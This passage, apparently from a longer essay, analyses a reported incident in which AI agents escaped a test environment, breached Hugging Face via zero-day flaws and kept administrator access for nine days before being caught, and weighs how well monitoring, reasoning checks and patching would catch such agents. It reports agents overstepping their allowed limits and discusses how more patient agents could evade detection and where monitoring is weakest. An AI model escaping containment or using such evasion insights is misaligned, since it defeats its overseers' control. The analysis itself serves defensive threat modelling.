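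Anthropic's four cases can at best show how visible an agent is when it isn't hiding. An agent that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to work quietly. If it still escapes notice for a while, a careful agent could probably do so for longer, but we can't tell from these cases how much longer. The selection effect in the record of human operators applies here too.

### Does late discovery count against the optimists?

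OpenAI took almost eight weeks after the first sign in late May to fully block the test, even though it is a leading AI company and its agents made no serious effort to hide from its staff. This casts doubt on O'Reilly and Woźniak's expectation that ordinary monitoring will expose self-copying agents.

The agents did leave traces, and the monitoring tools detected some of them quickly. The greater difficulty was understanding what they meant. To catch an intruder, defenders need an alarm, somebody to examine it and a correct judgment about what it shows. If 90% of intrusions raise an alarm and staff examine 90% of alarms but recognise only a quarter of the real intrusions, they will catch

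0.9 × 0.9 × 0.25 ≈ 20%

of them. Perfect sensors would raise this only to about 23%, whereas recognising three quarters of the intrusions would raise it to 61%.

OpenAI's staff had an unusually difficult judgment to make because they expected the agents to attack things. A scan for open ports in a dental clinic would have few innocent explanations. The case supports the warning by Air and colleagues that an agent is hardest to recognise where people do similar work legitimately, but it is weaker evidence about places where nobody does.

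It also doesn't test O'Reilly's main argument, which was that transferring a model's weights would be conspicuous. The models in these attacks ran on OpenAI's computers, so the agents didn't have to copy any weights to Hugging Face.

On the other hand, the agents gave themselves away by overloading a server. More patient agents might have kept their administrator access for much longer than nine days. OpenAI eventually caught these agents, but that is weak evidence that it would have caught careful ones.

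OpenAI now uses AI systems to check its agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It says the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But only whoever runs a model can read its reasoning this way. Hugging Face could not, and neither could the owner of a hijacked computer unless the agent had left its notes there.

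### Finding the flaws first

The ability to find unknown flaws, which got OpenAI's agents out of their test environment, can also help to fix those flaws. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. The release notes for a new version credit OpenAI with finding eight separate flaws (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). OpenAI's models had found some of them in a review after the incident. Finding so many in one widely used product suggests that an agent might not run short of zero-days soon, but users can now remove all eight by updating.

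Defenders have an advantage here because one fix can protect every customer who installs it. But an attacker needs only one flaw that they have missed. Suppose that a program contains 20 unknown flaws and an attacker can find any given one with a probability of 50%. If defenders have already fixed 90% of them, the chance that the attacker still finds at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.1)^20 ≈ 64%

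If defenders have fixed 99% of the flaws, the attacker's chance falls to about 10%. The calculation assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. An attacker that depends on a weaker model than the defenders use may mostly find flaws they have already fixed, which would lower its chances.

OpenAI plans to have its own models regularly attack its research systems to find weaknesses. A company that runs its own servers can do this and install the fixes, but the owner of a cheap TV box usually can't. Many such devices never receive an update, so even if defenders find a flaw first, it may remain on those devices until their owners throw them away. Publishing the fix can even help attackers who use tools like exploit_agent.

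An agent has little need for zero-days on those devices, though, as Kimwolf's spread showed. Zero-days matter more for reaching well-maintained machines, which are also more likely to have the powerful GPUs that an agent needs. But those machines are more likely to be monitored, so an agent that used a zero-day would often end up where its later behaviour was easier to notice. The main exceptions are the routers and gateways that espionage groups already use, because organisations depend on them but seldom monitor what happens inside them.
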